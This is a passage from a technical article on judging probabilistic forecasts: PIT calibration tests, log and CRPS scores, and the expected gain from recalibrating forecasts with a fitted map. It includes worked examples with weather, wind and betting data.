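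In *Evaluating density forecasts*, the article Tsyplakov was commenting on, Mitchell and Wallis (2011) thought the example unrealistic, partly because its outcomes are independent over time. Economic forecasters usually predict series in which the past helps to predict the future. In such series, a forecaster who neglects useful past data tends to produce PITs that are correlated over time, even if their histogram is flat. Mitchell and Wallis therefore asked for PITs that are both uniform and independent, which they called complete calibration. In their own example, which used a more realistic series, statistical tests could tell the competing forecasts apart. They concluded that forecasters did not need sharpness as a further criterion.

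In the experiment that Wallis (2011) describes in *Combining Forecasts*, each outcome depends on the previous two, plus noise with variance 1. One forecaster uses only the latest observation and another only the one before it, and each issues the correct normal distribution given what she uses. Both have flat PIT histograms. The experimenters simulated 500 series of 150 outcomes and applied Jeremy Berkowitz's test, which converts the PITs to normal quantiles and checks that these have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation from one period to the next. In a strongly persistent series, the test rejected both forecasters every time.

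In a series with little dependence, the test rejected the forecaster with the latest observation in 17% of samples and the other forecaster in 30%. But the forecast variances that Wallis reports, 1.04 and 1.02, imply that the second forecaster had a slightly better expected log score. A test that compared log scores with those of the ideal forecast rejected the first forecaster in 25% of samples and the second in 15%. So the reply is right that tests of independence catch many forecasts with flat histograms, but a calibration test's rejection rate is a poor guide to how good a forecast is.

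Tsyplakov agreed that a separate sharpness criterion seems excessive, but his reason was that a proper score already balances sharpness against calibration, while perfect auto-calibration may be impossible in practice. He also objected that uniform, independent PITs are not enough when forecasters have information beyond the history of the series. He added that even ideal forecasts several steps ahead generally have dependent PITs.

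In practice, requiring a flat PIT histogram and choosing by log score lead to different choices when no available forecast is both calibrated and well informed. If the only candidates are the too-wide and climatological forecasters, someone who requires a flat histogram must choose the climatological one, but the too-wide one has the better log score. The log score has no threshold for calibration, and a nat of resolution offsets a nat of reliability penalty.

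Gneiting and colleagues found a similar conflict in wind forecasts. They compared three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at Stateline, a wind farm on the border between Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts from each. A simple method formed its distribution by adding its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed, and its PIT histogram looked flat. A standard time-series model had a humped histogram, with 55.6% of outcomes inside its 50% intervals, but its 90% intervals were narrower, averaging 6.55 metres per second against 7.51 for the simple method.

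A set of 19 values has no density, so the paper used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This is the integral of the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and lower is better. The time-series model scored 1.12 and the simple method 1.20, so the time-series model had the better score despite its worse histogram. A third method, which also used wind data from nearby sites, had a histogram that looked flat, the narrowest intervals and a CRPS of 0.97, so it was the best method whether judged by histogram and interval width or by CRPS.

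Scores differ in how much resolution makes up for a given miscalibration. For the four forecasters in the table, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecast, 0.58 for the too-wide one, 0.61 for the too-narrow one and 0.80 for the climatological one. The too-narrow forecaster ranks last under the log score but beats the climatological forecaster under the CRPS. Bröcker warns more generally that poor reliability in one forecast can offset poor resolution in another, so nobody can say in advance how a proper score will rank miscalibrated forecasts, even if one carries all the information in the other.

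### Forecasts built to pass calibration tests

PIT tests can completely miss a forecaster's lack of information. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value largely determines the next through a scrambling step. This step converts the last value to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a large integer, keeps only the fractional part and converts that back to a normal value. The result is combined with a little noise to give the next value. Over the long run the series follows N(0, 1), and someone who forecasts N(0, 1) every time passes the usual PIT tests. If the noise has variance 0.01, a forecaster who knows the scrambling rule scores 2.3 nats better per outcome. Comparing scores reveals this difference only if somebody issues the better forecast.

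PIT tests can also pass a forecast whose probabilities are absurd. Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, gives a recipe that works for any data. The forecaster picks a value B below every possible outcome and a value A above them all. Each day, the forecaster draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and assigns probability u to B and 1 − u to A, so all the probability is on values that cannot occur. The outcome always lands between B and A, where the cumulative probability is u, so the PIT is u. Because u is drawn afresh each day, the PITs are uniform and independent.

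Taylor tried this on 10,000 simulated series in each of several settings, replacing the two points with narrow normal densities 100 standard deviations either side of the mean. With 1,000 forecasts per series and a 5% significance level, Berkowitz's test rejected the strategic forecast in 4.9% of series, about as often as it rejected the true distribution. When honest forecasters fitted a model of the correct form to only 10 past observations and issued 100 forecasts, the test rejected them in 63% of series with moderate dependence and 96% of those with strong dependence, but rejected the strategic forecast in only 5%. A rule that considers only calibrated forecasts would therefore have favoured the strategic forecaster over these honest ones.

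Taylor fixes this by adding the median of the forecast to the test. When u is above one half, the median is near B and the PIT is high, and when u is below one half, the median is near A and the PIT is low. The PIT is therefore predictable from the forecast itself, which cannot happen with auto-calibrated forecasts. Adding the mean instead would not have worked, since a forecaster can choose A and B to give the forecast any mean. With 100 or more forecasts, the extended test rejected the strategic forecast in every series, though Taylor does not claim that the new test is impossible to game.

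The strategic forecast also scores very poorly. Its CRPS was 7.69 in a setting where the true distribution scored 0.56. In Taylor's simulations, a typical outcome lay about 10,000 forecast standard deviations from the nearer peak, giving a log score of about −50 million nats. In the original two-point version, the forecast assigns zero probability to the values that occur, so its log score is −∞.

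Taylor points out that a forecaster could improve the CRPS by moving A and B closer together, while doing only slightly worse in the calibration tests, and could improve it further by centring the forecast on someone else's good point prediction. The split of the log score shows the limits of such adjustments. If A, B and u carry no information about Y, the resolution is zero, and the expected log score cannot exceed that of the long-run distribution. A borrowed point prediction adds resolution, but the reliability penalty still lowers the forecaster's expected score whenever her densities differ from Q, even if her PIT histogram is flat.

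## What recalibration does to the score

Recalibration fits a single calibration model h to past PITs and applies it to every new forecast, to try to recover all or part of the reliability term. The effect on the log score has an exact formula, which is easiest to see if we first treat h as known.

### The recalibrated density

The calibration model h is a density on the interval from 0 to 1. The recalibrated forecast is

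f*(y) = h(F(y)) f(y).

Suppose outcomes have landed between the forecaster's 40th and 60th percentiles 30% of the time, rather than the 20% they should have. Then h is about 1.5 on that range, and recalibration raises the forecast density there by half. The factor is the same every day, even though the range runs from about 17.5 to 18.5 degrees under N(18, 4) and from 10.7 to 11.3 under N(11, 1).

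The new function is a proper density. It is never negative, and substituting u = F(y), so that du = f(y) dy, gives

∫ h(F(y)) f(y) dy = ∫ h(u) du = 1.

Integrating the recalibrated density up to y gives the cumulative distribution H(F(y)), where H is the cumulative distribution of h. The PIT of the recalibrated forecast is therefore H(U). If h equals the true PIT density π, then H is the true cumulative distribution of U, and H(U) is uniform by the one-line proof in the first section, so the recalibrated forecasts are probabilistically calibrated. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) states this for regression models, where one map H gives a valid distribution for every input and a uniform PIT over all inputs together.

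Reweighting can't put density where the forecaster gave none. If f is zero over a range, F is flat there, so all outcomes in the range share one PIT value, and multiplying f by any h still gives zero. Graziani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring f to be positive everywhere. Wu and Griffin require this only where the true density is positive.

### The gain, once and on average

Taking logarithms of the recalibrated density at the observed value gives

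log f*(y) − log f(y) = log h(F(y)) = log h(U).

The gain on each occasion is log h(U), so it depends on the outcome only through the PIT. The reading of 21 degrees under N(18, 4) had a PIT of 0.933, so recalibration changes its score by log h(0.933). The change is the same for any other outcome at its forecast's 93.3rd percentile, whether the quantity is a temperature or an exchange rate. Anyone who has kept a forecaster's PITs can calculate how much a given h would have gained over the whole record without returning to the forecasts.

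Over a long run of forecasts U has density π, so the expected gain is ∫ π log h. Writing log h as log π − log(π/h) splits it in two:

∫ π log h = ∫ π log π − ∫ π log(π/h) = KL(π‖uniform) − KL(π‖h).

The first divergence measures how miscalibrated the original forecasts were and does not depend on h. The second measures how far h is from the true PIT density, π. An inexact h therefore still helps if it is closer to π, by that measure, than the uniform density.

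The second divergence is zero when h = π, and the expected gain is then KL(π‖uniform). Rumack and colleagues proved this case and expressed the gain as the negative entropy of the PIT density. Since KL(π‖h) is never negative, no other h has a higher expected gain, and Wu and Griffin state the result as an upper bound. A forecaster whose PIT histogram is already nearly flat can gain almost nothing from any single map.

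### Correcting a forecast that is too wide

The forecaster who knows μ but issues N(μ, 2), when the truth is N(μ, 1), has the PIT density

π(u) = √2 exp(−q²/2),

where q is again the standard normal quantile at u. An outcome y lies (y − μ)/√2 forecast standard deviations from the mean, so q² = (y − μ)²/2, and the correction multiplies the forecast density by √2 exp(−(y − μ)²/4). The forecast density itself is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/4), with a √2 in its denominator from the standard deviation. The two factors of √2 cancel and the exponents add up to −(y − μ)²/2, which leaves the density of N(μ, 1). Recalibration has recovered the ideal forecast. Rumack and colleagues illustrate the method with the same pair of variances.

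The expected gain is the average of log π(U), which is log √2 minus half the average of q². Since (Y − μ)² averages 1, q² averages one half, and the gain is

0.3466 − 0.25 = 0.0966 nats.

This is the whole reliability penalty of the too-wide forecaster in the previous section. It equals 0.139 bits, so a Kelly bettor who used the corrected forecast against a bookmaker who used the original would multiply his wealth by about 1.10 per round.

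The same steps recover N(μ, 1) from a forecast that is too narrow or one that is half a unit too high.

| Original forecast | PIT density | Expected gain in nats | Occasions on which the score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 2) | √2 exp(−q²/2) | 0.097 | 76% |
| N(μ, 0.25) | ½ exp(3q²/8) | 0.807 | 50% |
| N(μ + 0.5, 1) | exp(−q/2 − 1/8) | 0.125 | 60% |

Even a perfect correction often lowers the score. Narrowing the too-wide forecast raises the score by at most 0.347 nats, when the outcome is exactly μ, but lowers it by 1.90 nats when the outcome is 3 units away. Widening the too-narrow forecast lowers the score about half the time, by no more than 0.693 nats, but raises it a lot when the outcome is far out in the tail of the original forecast.

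### Why the result is usually not ideal

In all three cases the forecaster makes the same error every time, measured on the forecast's own probability scale. Most forecasters are less consistent, so a single recalibration map can correct only their average error.

To separate the two parts, let π_F be the PIT density over just those occasions when the forecaster issues F. As before, Q is the true distribution of Y on those occasions. For each F, KL(Q‖F) equals KL(π_F‖uniform), as the first section explained. Averaging π_F over all forecasts gives π, so the reliability term becomes

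E[KL(Q‖F)] = E[∫ π_F log π_F] = KL(π‖uniform) + E[KL(π_F‖π)].

The last term is the mutual information between the PIT and the forecast. It is zero only if the PIT density is the same for every forecast she issues. A single recalibration map can recover at most KL(π‖uniform) of the loss, so the mutual information remains.

The same algebra applies to everything the forecaster knew, including facts her forecast does not reveal. Her average shortfall from the ideal forecast is KL(π‖uniform) plus the mutual information between the PIT and all her information. If the climatological forecaster was able to look at μ, her shortfall is 0.347 nats. Her pooled PITs are uniform, so all of the shortfall is mutual information and a single map gains nothing. Hamill's head forecaster with three students falls short by 0.103 nats on average. He knows which student made each forecast, but his pooled PITs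 are so nearly uniform that a single map would recover almost none of that shortfall.

This also explains an apparent disagreement between two versions of the result. In Wu and Griffin's identity, π is the PIT density for a single period, so a map that matched π in every period would turn each forecast into the ideal one. Rumack and colleagues average the PIT density over many occasions, and pooling can only reduce the divergence from uniform. Graziani and colleagues, who also use the average, state that their recalibrated forecast generally differs from the ideal one, even with a very large record. They prove that it is closer to the ideal forecast on average than the original was, provided the estimate of π is good.

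### Two states with opposite errors

A small example shows how much pooling can hide. Suppose a forecaster's temperature forecasts are too wide in winter (state A) and too narrow in summer (state B). In state A the PIT density is 1.5 on the central half of the scale, from 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.5 outside it. In state B it is 0.5 on the central half and 1.5 outside. In either state the forecaster loses

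0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 = 0.1308 nats

per forecast compared with the true density. Anyone can tell the state from the forecast, because winter forecasts are colder, so the reliability term is 0.1308 as well.

If the two states are equally common, the pooled PIT density is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 everywhere. The histogram is flat, the best single map leaves every forecast as it was, and the forecaster recovers none of the 0.1308 nats. If state A is three times as common as state B, the pooled density is 1.25 in the centre and 0.75 outside, and the best single map gains

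0.625 log 1.25 + 0.375 log 0.75 = 0.0316 nats.

| Share of forecasts in state A | Pooled PIT density, centre and outside | Gain in state A | Gain in state B | Average gain | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1308 |
| 75% | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.0954 | −0.1600 | 0.0316 | 0.0992 |
| 90% | 1.40 and 0.60 | 0.1246 | −0.2990 | 0.0823 | 0.0485 |
| 100% | 1.50 and 0.50 | 0.1308 | – | 0.1308 | 0 |

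Recalibration improves the score in the common state but worsens it in the rare one. Summer forecasts were already too narrow, and a map learned mostly from winter narrows them further. When state A occurs 90% of the time, forecasts in state B score 0.30 nats worse on average than before, although the average over all forecasts improves. This map is therefore a poor choice for someone who needs good forecasts mainly in state B. A separate map for each state would recover the full 0.1308 nats, which is the aim of methods that let the map vary with the state.

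The same thing happens with real models. *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (2024) describes models whose 95% intervals contained about 95% of test outcomes after a single correction, but whose coverage was still wrong among cases selected by some feature of the input or forecast. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) raises a similar concern for users who care only about one region of outcomes, since errors that differ from case to case can cancel when cases are pooled. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) keeps the formula h(F(y)) f(y) but estimates a different PIT density for each input.

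### Where the method came from, and whether PITs must be independent

Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell published an early version of the recalibration method in *Recalibrating software reliability models* in 1990. Rumack and colleagues describe it as a correction, based on the empirical cumulative distribution, that can be applied to any forecast of a single number.

Economists arrived at the idea separately. In *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration* (1998), Diebold, Hahn and Tay compared it to a standard correction for point forecasts, in which the forecaster regresses past outcomes on past predictions and uses the fitted line to adjust the next prediction. They traced the basic idea back at least to Fackler and King (1990) and extended it to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the mark and the yen against the dollar. The journal version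 appeared in 1999 as *Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation And Calibration In Financial Risk Management*.

Their justification was stricter than the one above. In any period, the true density equals the forecast density times that period's PIT density. If the PITs are independent and identically distributed, the PIT density is the same in every period, so a forecaster can estimate it from the past and recover the true density. They showed that the PITs meet this condition if the forecaster gets the centre and scale right each time and is wrong only about the shape of the distribution, always in the same way. For example, an exchange-rate forecaster might model the changing volatility correctly but assume normal returns when actual returns have fat tails. The forecaster can then use the PITs to correct the shape. Diebold, Hahn and Tay stressed that the method does not always apply.

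Their assumption removes the mutual information from the split above. If the forecaster's only information is the past of the series, past outcomes and past PITs determine each other. A PIT that is independent of all earlier PITs is then independent of everything she knew, so a single map can recover the whole loss.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) brought the method to machine learning. Its version corrects the cumulative distribution rather than the density. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantile, the corrected forecast assigns that quantile a cumulative probability of 80%. Isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, gives the map from stated to corrected probabilities. With enough independent data from one distribution, the method guarantees calibration.

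They tested the map on eight standard datasets, measuring error by the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. The map reduced the error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six and slightly increased it on the other two, where the original error was 0.053 and 0.073.

The link to the log score developed alongside these methods. Wu and Griffin credit Berkowitz (2001) with showing that the log density of PITs converted to normal quantiles equals the difference in log score between the true density and the forecast. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) and Hall and Mitchell (2007) used this result to relate a forecast's KL divergence from the true density to its PITs' KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

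Real PITs are often correlated. Weather centres issue forecasts at intervals shorter than the time over which atmospheric conditions stay correlated, so today's error tends to resemble yesterday's. It was unclear how much this correlation would harm recalibration until Graziani and colleagues showed that the expected gain does not require independent PITs. The total gain over n forecasts is log h(U₁) + … + log h(Uₙ), and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms depend on one another. If π is the average of the n PIT densities, the expected gain per forecast is still ∫ π log h. The identity then follows as before, provided that the average PIT density in future matches the one that h describes.

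Correlation among the PITs makes the realized gain less predictable. For the forecaster who issues N(μ, 2), the gain on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.354 nats. Over 100 independent outcomes, the average gain has a standard error of 0.035, and the chance that the perfect correction scores worse than the original forecast is below 1%. If the PITs instead came in runs of ten identical values, the expected gain would still be 0.0966 nats, but the standard error would be 0.112, and the perfect correction would score worse over 100 outcomes about 18% of the time.

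## How wrong a calibration model can be and still help

Nobody knows the true PIT density π exactly, so every calibration model in use is wrong to some degree. The expected gain is KL(π‖uniform) − KL(π‖h), as the previous section showed. Recalibration therefore raises the expected log score exactly when

KL(π‖h) < KL(π‖uniform).

A uniform calibration density leaves the forecast unchanged, so to improve the score, h only has to be closer to π than the uniform density is. If h is further away, the recalibrated forecast scores worse than the original, as Wu and Griffin point out.

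Equivalently, recalibration improves the expected score exactly when it brings the pooled PITs closer to uniform in KL divergence. The recalibrated forecast has PIT H(U). Relabeling U as H(U) doesn't change KL divergence, so the new PITs diverge from uniform by KL(π‖h).

### Three kinds of imperfection

The calibration model may differ from π, the recalibrated forecast may differ from the ideal one, and π may have changed since the forecaster fitted h. These three problems have different consequences.

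A recalibrated forecast can improve on the original without being ideal, because any loss that a single map fails to remove was already in the original forecast. A change in the PIT density π is more serious. The gain depends on the PIT density of future forecasts, so the condition must hold for that density, and a model that was exact when the forecaster fitted it can later fail. Rumack and colleagues therefore assume, in their formula for the gain, that the PIT distribution is the same in the training and test data.

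### A two-cell example

In the previous section, a forecaster was too wide in one state and too narrow in another. When the first state occurred three quarters of the time, 62.5% of outcomes fell in the central half of her forecasts, between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose her calibration model puts this share at q. It then multiplies the forecast density by 2q in the centre and by 2(1 − q) outside, and the expected gain is

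0.625 log(2q) + 0.375 log(2(1 − q)).

| q | h in the centre | h outside | KL(π‖h) | Expected gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.103 | −0.071 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0316 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.0115 | 0.0201 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0316 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.0128 | 0.0187 |
| 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.0318 | −0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.081 | −0.050 |
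| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.268 | −0.236 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.072 | −1.040 |

The gain is positive for q between 0.5 and about 0.74. The best possible gain is 0.0316 nats, and a model with q = 0.7, though clearly wrong, still achieves about three fifths of it. When q is below 0.5 or above about 0.74, the model worsens the score, and the loss soon exceeds the best possible gain. At q = 0.9, the loss is more than seven times as large as that gain.

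The same comparison applies to betting. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) shows that a bettor in Kelly's horse race gains at fair odds only if his probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the bettor's probabilities have to be closer by a margin, and a cut of just over 3% would cancel even the best correction in the table.

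The example also shows how far the true share in the central half can drift before a correction that was exact when fitted starts to hurt. Suppose the forecaster fits q = 0.625 correctly, and the true share then changes to p. The gain becomes p log 1.25 + (1 − p) log 0.75, which is positive only while p is above 0.563. If she narrows her forecasts until p is 0.5 but keeps applying the old correction, she loses 0.032 nats per forecast.

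### Up to about twice too strong

Both limits in the example come from one approximation. Write π = 1 + a and h = 1 + b, where a is the true miscalibration and b is the correction. Each integrates to zero, because π and h are both densities. If a and b are small, log(1 + b) is close to b − b²/2, and dropping terms of third order gives

∫ π log h ≈ ∫ ab − ½ ∫ b² = ½ ∫ a² − ½ ∫ (a − b)².

For small errors, then, h has to be closer to π than the uniform density is in mean squared distance. If the correction has the right shape but k times the right strength, b = ka and the gain is

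(k − k²/2) ∫ a².

This is positive for k between 0 and 2 and largest at k = 1, so a correction in the right direction helps until it is about twice the right size. In the two-cell example, the right correction raises the central share by 0.125, and the gain disappears when the increase reaches 0.24, which is 1.92 times as large. The same rule gives the limit on drift, since a fixed correction stops helping once the miscalibration has shrunk to about half its original size.

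A correction at half the optimal strength captures three quarters of the available gain, while one at twice the optimal strength captures none. A forecaster who is unsure of the optimal strength should therefore prefer a weaker correction.

A calibration model can also contain errors unrelated to the true miscalibration. Suppose b = a + e, where ∫ ae = 0. The gain is then ½∫a² − ½∫e², so the correction helps as long as the unrelated error is smaller in mean square than the miscalibration. Chance unevenness in a PIT histogram produces errors of this kind, and if the forecaster is nearly calibrated, even small ones can cancel the gain.

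A similar rule applies to gambling. If a bettor has probability ½ + δ of winning an even-money bet and stakes a fraction s of his wealth, his growth rate is approximately 2δs − s²/2. It is highest at s = 2δ and falls to zero at twice that stake. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, find the same dependence on squared error in a bet between two friends. One thinks an event has probability 20% and the other 30%, and they bet at odds corresponding to 25%. If the stakes are proportional to each friend's perceived advantage, the expected winnings are proportional to the difference between their squared errors, so the friend closer to the truth gains on average. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, for which squared error is the wrong measure. The factor of two has the same restriction, because the approximation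 fails where h is close to zero.

The factor can differ considerably from two when the miscalibration is large. Three forecasters from earlier sections illustrate this, all with outcomes drawn from N(μ, 1).

| Original forecast | Right correction | Correction at which the gain disappears | Ratio of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ + 0.5, 1) | lower the mean by 0.5 | lower it by 1 | 2 |
| N(μ, 2) | cut the standard deviation from 1.41 to 1 | cut it to 0.75 | 1.6 |
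| N(μ, 0.25) | raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 | raise it to 3.55 | 6.1 |

The rule is exact for a pure shift in the mean. Making a forecast too narrow cancels the gain sooner, and making it too wide cancels the gain much later, because the log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The original N(μ, 0.25) is so overconfident that even a forecast with more than three times the true standard deviation scores better.

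### Shrinking the correction

If a correction may be too strong, the forecaster can mix it with no correction at all. For λ between 0 and 1, the shrunk model is

1 − λ + λh,

and the resulting forecast is a mixture of the original density, with weight 1 − λ, and the fully recalibrated density, with weight λ. The expected gain is ∫ π log(1 + λ(h − 1)), which is zero at λ = 0. Its slope there is

∫ π (h − 1) = ∫ (π − 1)(h − 1),

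where the two sides agree because h − 1 integrates to zero. If this integral is positive, some small λ gives a gain. If it is zero or negative, no λ does, because the logarithm is concave and the gain can only bend downwards from its starting slope.

The slope is positive exactly when ∫ πh, the ordinary average of the factor h(U) by which recalibration multiplies the density at the outcome, is above 1. The full correction improves the score only if the geometric average of that factor is above 1, which is a stricter condition. With q = 0.9, the factor is 1.8 for 62.5% of outcomes and 0.2 for the rest, so the ordinary average is 1.2 and the geometric average is 0.79. The full correction therefore loses 0.236 nats, while any positive λ below about 0.6 gives a gain. The best choice is λ = 0.3125, which reduces q to 0.625 and gives the full gain of 0.0316 nats.

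Shrinking a correction can't fix its shape, and in the two-cell example only the strength could be wrong. Suppose instead that the forecaster models each quarter of the PIT scale separately. The true densities are 0.75, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.75, but her model adds a false tilt and gives 0.35, 1.05, 1.45 and 1.15. Applied in full, this correction loses 0.039 nats. At the best λ, about 0.38, it gains 0.012 nats, well short of the 0.0316 available, because shrinking weakens the real hump along with the false tilt.

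Bettors do the same thing when they hold back cash. At fair odds, a stake spread over all the horses in proportion to the bookmaker's probabilities always returns the amount staked, so it is equivalent to cash. A bettor who bets a fraction λ of his money according to his own probabilities and keeps the rest has in effect shrunk those probabilities towards the bookmaker's. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes this as a simple heuristic that works very well in practice and helps whenever the probability estimates are wrong. With Kelly's stakes and λ = ½, it is called the "half-Kelly" strategy.

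Several recalibration methods include shrinkage. Rumack and colleagues mix two fitted corrections with a "null correction" that leaves the forecast unchanged, and choose the weights that give the best log score on held-out seasons. Wu and Griffin penalize the parameters of their static map for moving away from no correction. Their time-varying methods average several maps, one of which never changes the forecast. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* corrects the forecast only above a chosen threshold. It applies the formula above to the cumulative distribution of the PIT within that tail, with λ = 0.9 in its tests on real data.

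Because the logarithm is concave, the gain from an average of several corrections is at least the average of their separate gains, and it can be much larger. In the two-cell example, q = 0.4 and q = 0.9 are both harmful, but an equal mixture has q = 0.65 and gains 0.030 nats.

Shrinking a correction that is already right gives up some of the gain, and with a fixed λ below 1 this loss remains however much data the forecaster collects. The loss is often small. With q = 0.625, the gain falls from 0.0316 to 0.0313 at λ = 0.9 and to 0.0235 at λ = 0.5.

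### Wrong directions and empty ranges

If a correction goes in the wrong direction, ∫ (π − 1)(h − 1) is negative, and shrinking the correction cannot make it useful. In the two-cell example, this happens for any q below 0.5, because the model then widens forecasts that are already too wide. With q = 0.4 the loss is 0.071 nats, which shrinking reduces but does not eliminate unless λ = 0.

Recalibration can make forecasts worse when a forecaster pools occasions on which the forecasts are miscalibrated in different ways. Rumack and colleagues found this problem in influenza forecasts of season-long quantities such as the peak week. Late in the season the peak has almost certainly passed, so the forecasts put nearly all their probability on the correct week and the PITs come out at about one half. PITs bunched at one half look like a sign of underconfidence. Using them to recalibrate forecasts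 from earlier in the season, when the peak is still to come, wrongly makes those forecasts more confident.

The other serious failure is a model that is close to zero where outcomes do fall. If h equals a small number ε over a range that contains a share m of the outcomes, that range contributes m log ε to the expected gain, which falls without limit as ε approaches zero. In the table, the model with q = 0.99 puts h at 0.02 outside the central half and loses 1.04 nats. Each further tenfold cut in that density lowers the expected gain by about another 0.86 nats. Setting h too high is much less dangerous, because h must integrate to 1 and a tall, narrow spike takes little density from elsewhere.

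A histogram with an empty bin is the simplest example of such a model. If a forecaster uses the raw histogram of past PITs as h, and no past PIT fell in some bin, every future forecast will give zero density to the corresponding outcomes. The first time one of those outcomes occurs, the forecast scores −∞.

Smooth models can have a milder version of the same fault. Forecasters often use the beta density, a two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that can be humped, U-shaped or tilted. Rumack and colleagues warn that it is either zero or infinite at each end of the interval, unless one of its parameters is exactly 1, so it can be far from the true PIT density in the tails. The humped beta density 6u(1 − u) lowers the score by 5.1 nats when an outcome has a PIT of 0.001. If the PITs are really uniform, the average loss is only 0.21 nats, because outcomes so close to the ends are rare.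 The average loss would be larger for the simulated financial returns in the first section, whose histogram had a bump in the middle and also rose at both ends, a shape no single beta density has.

Shrinkage limits this damage. The model 1 − λ + λh never falls below 1 − λ, so no outcome can lower the score by more than −log(1 − λ). This limit is 0.69 nats for λ = 0.5 and 2.30 nats for λ = 0.9.

### What Graziani and colleagues proved

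Graziani and colleagues call their recalibrated system "demonstrably superior to the original" in their *International Journal of Forecasting* abstract. They show in Theorem 1 that the ideal forecast is, on average, closer in KL divergence to the recalibrated forecast than to the original, unless those two are identical. They also show that the recalibrated PITs are uniform on average. How much this guarantees depends on what the averages are taken over.

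The theorem assumes that the forecasting system is roughly stationary, so that past miscalibration is a guide to future miscalibration. It also assumes that an ideal density exists for every state of the forecaster's information, and that the published density is positive everywhere. The modeller does not know π, but she has a posterior distribution over it, which weights each candidate density by how probable she finds it after seeing the past PITs. Her calibration model h is the mean of this posterior, so h(u) is the weighted average of the candidates' densities at u.

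The proof then takes two steps. If a particular candidate π were the truth, the expected gain over all states of the forecaster's information would be ∫ π log h. This expression is linear in π, so averaging it over the posterior replaces π with its mean, which is h:

∫ h log h = KL(h‖uniform) ≥ 0.

For the second part, under a candidate π, the recalibrated PIT has density π(u)/h(u) at H(u). The posterior average of π(u) is h(u), so the posterior average of this ratio is 1.

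Both results are averages over the modeller's beliefs, and neither involves the true PIT density. Graziani and colleagues call this a curious feature and acknowledge that the theorem would hold for any posterior, "even one that is wildly incorrect" about the shape of π. The first part of the theorem restates strict propriety, since someone who believes that the PITs follow h expects a better score from h than from any other model, including no correction.

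Suppose, in the two-cell example, that the modeller gives equal probability to central shares of 0.85 and 0.95, and so uses q = 0.9. She expects to gain 0.258 nats per forecast if the share is 0.85 and 0.478 if it is 0.95, an average of 0.368, so the theorem holds under her beliefs. But the true share is 0.625, and she loses 0.236 nats per forecast. Calibration also gets worse, because her new 90% interval is the old 50% interval relabelled, and it contains only 62.5% of outcomes.

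A modeller's long-run gain from recalibration is ∫ π log h, where π is the true density and h is her estimate of it. Graziani and colleagues say this gain can be negative, and they expect it to be strongly positive only if h is close to π. A modeller can't judge how close h is from the gain she expects, because too strong a correction also raises the expected gain. At q = 0.74, a modeller who believes her own model expects to gain 0.120 nats, nearly four times the most that any correction could achieve, but she actually gains nothing.

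The theorem shows that the argument for recalibration does not depend on independent PITs or on a particular way of estimating π. Graziani and colleagues conclude that histograms, kernel estimates and isotonic regression should also work, provided that the estimate is reasonably close to π and not too uncertain. But the theorem does not provide a way to tell whether an estimate is close. They suggest measuring fit quality by averaging KL(π‖h) over the posterior, but caution that this measure evaluates the model under its own assumptions and cannot directly detect a mistaken model. A more direct check is to average log h(U) over forecasts not used in the fitting, which estimates the realized gain regardless of the modeller's assumptions.

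## Estimating the correction from a limited record

A forecaster who fits a calibration model to past PITs and then measures the gain on those same PITs will never find a loss. Maximum likelihood chooses, from a family of densities, the h with the highest average of log h(U) over the record. If the family includes h = 1, which leaves every forecast unchanged and gains zero, the average gain from the chosen h can't be negative. Rumack and colleagues guarantee this for their method, but only on the training data.

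The guarantee holds even when nothing needs correcting. Suppose a perfect forecaster has 20 PITs and fits a histogram with 1,000 bins. The PITs will most likely fall in 20 different bins, each with a height of 50, for an apparent gain of log 50, or 3.91 nats per forecast. The next PIT then has a 98% chance of landing in an empty bin, where the recalibrated density is zero and the score is −∞.

### What each parameter costs

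In the two-cell example of the previous section, the forecaster needs only one number, the share of outcomes that fall in the central half of her forecasts. Let the true share be p, and let q be the share she observes in n independent outcomes. If she uses q and the error is small,

KL(π‖h) ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the average loss is 1/(2n), whatever p is. q fits the record better than p by the same average amount, so the gain she measures on the record is too high by 1/n on average.

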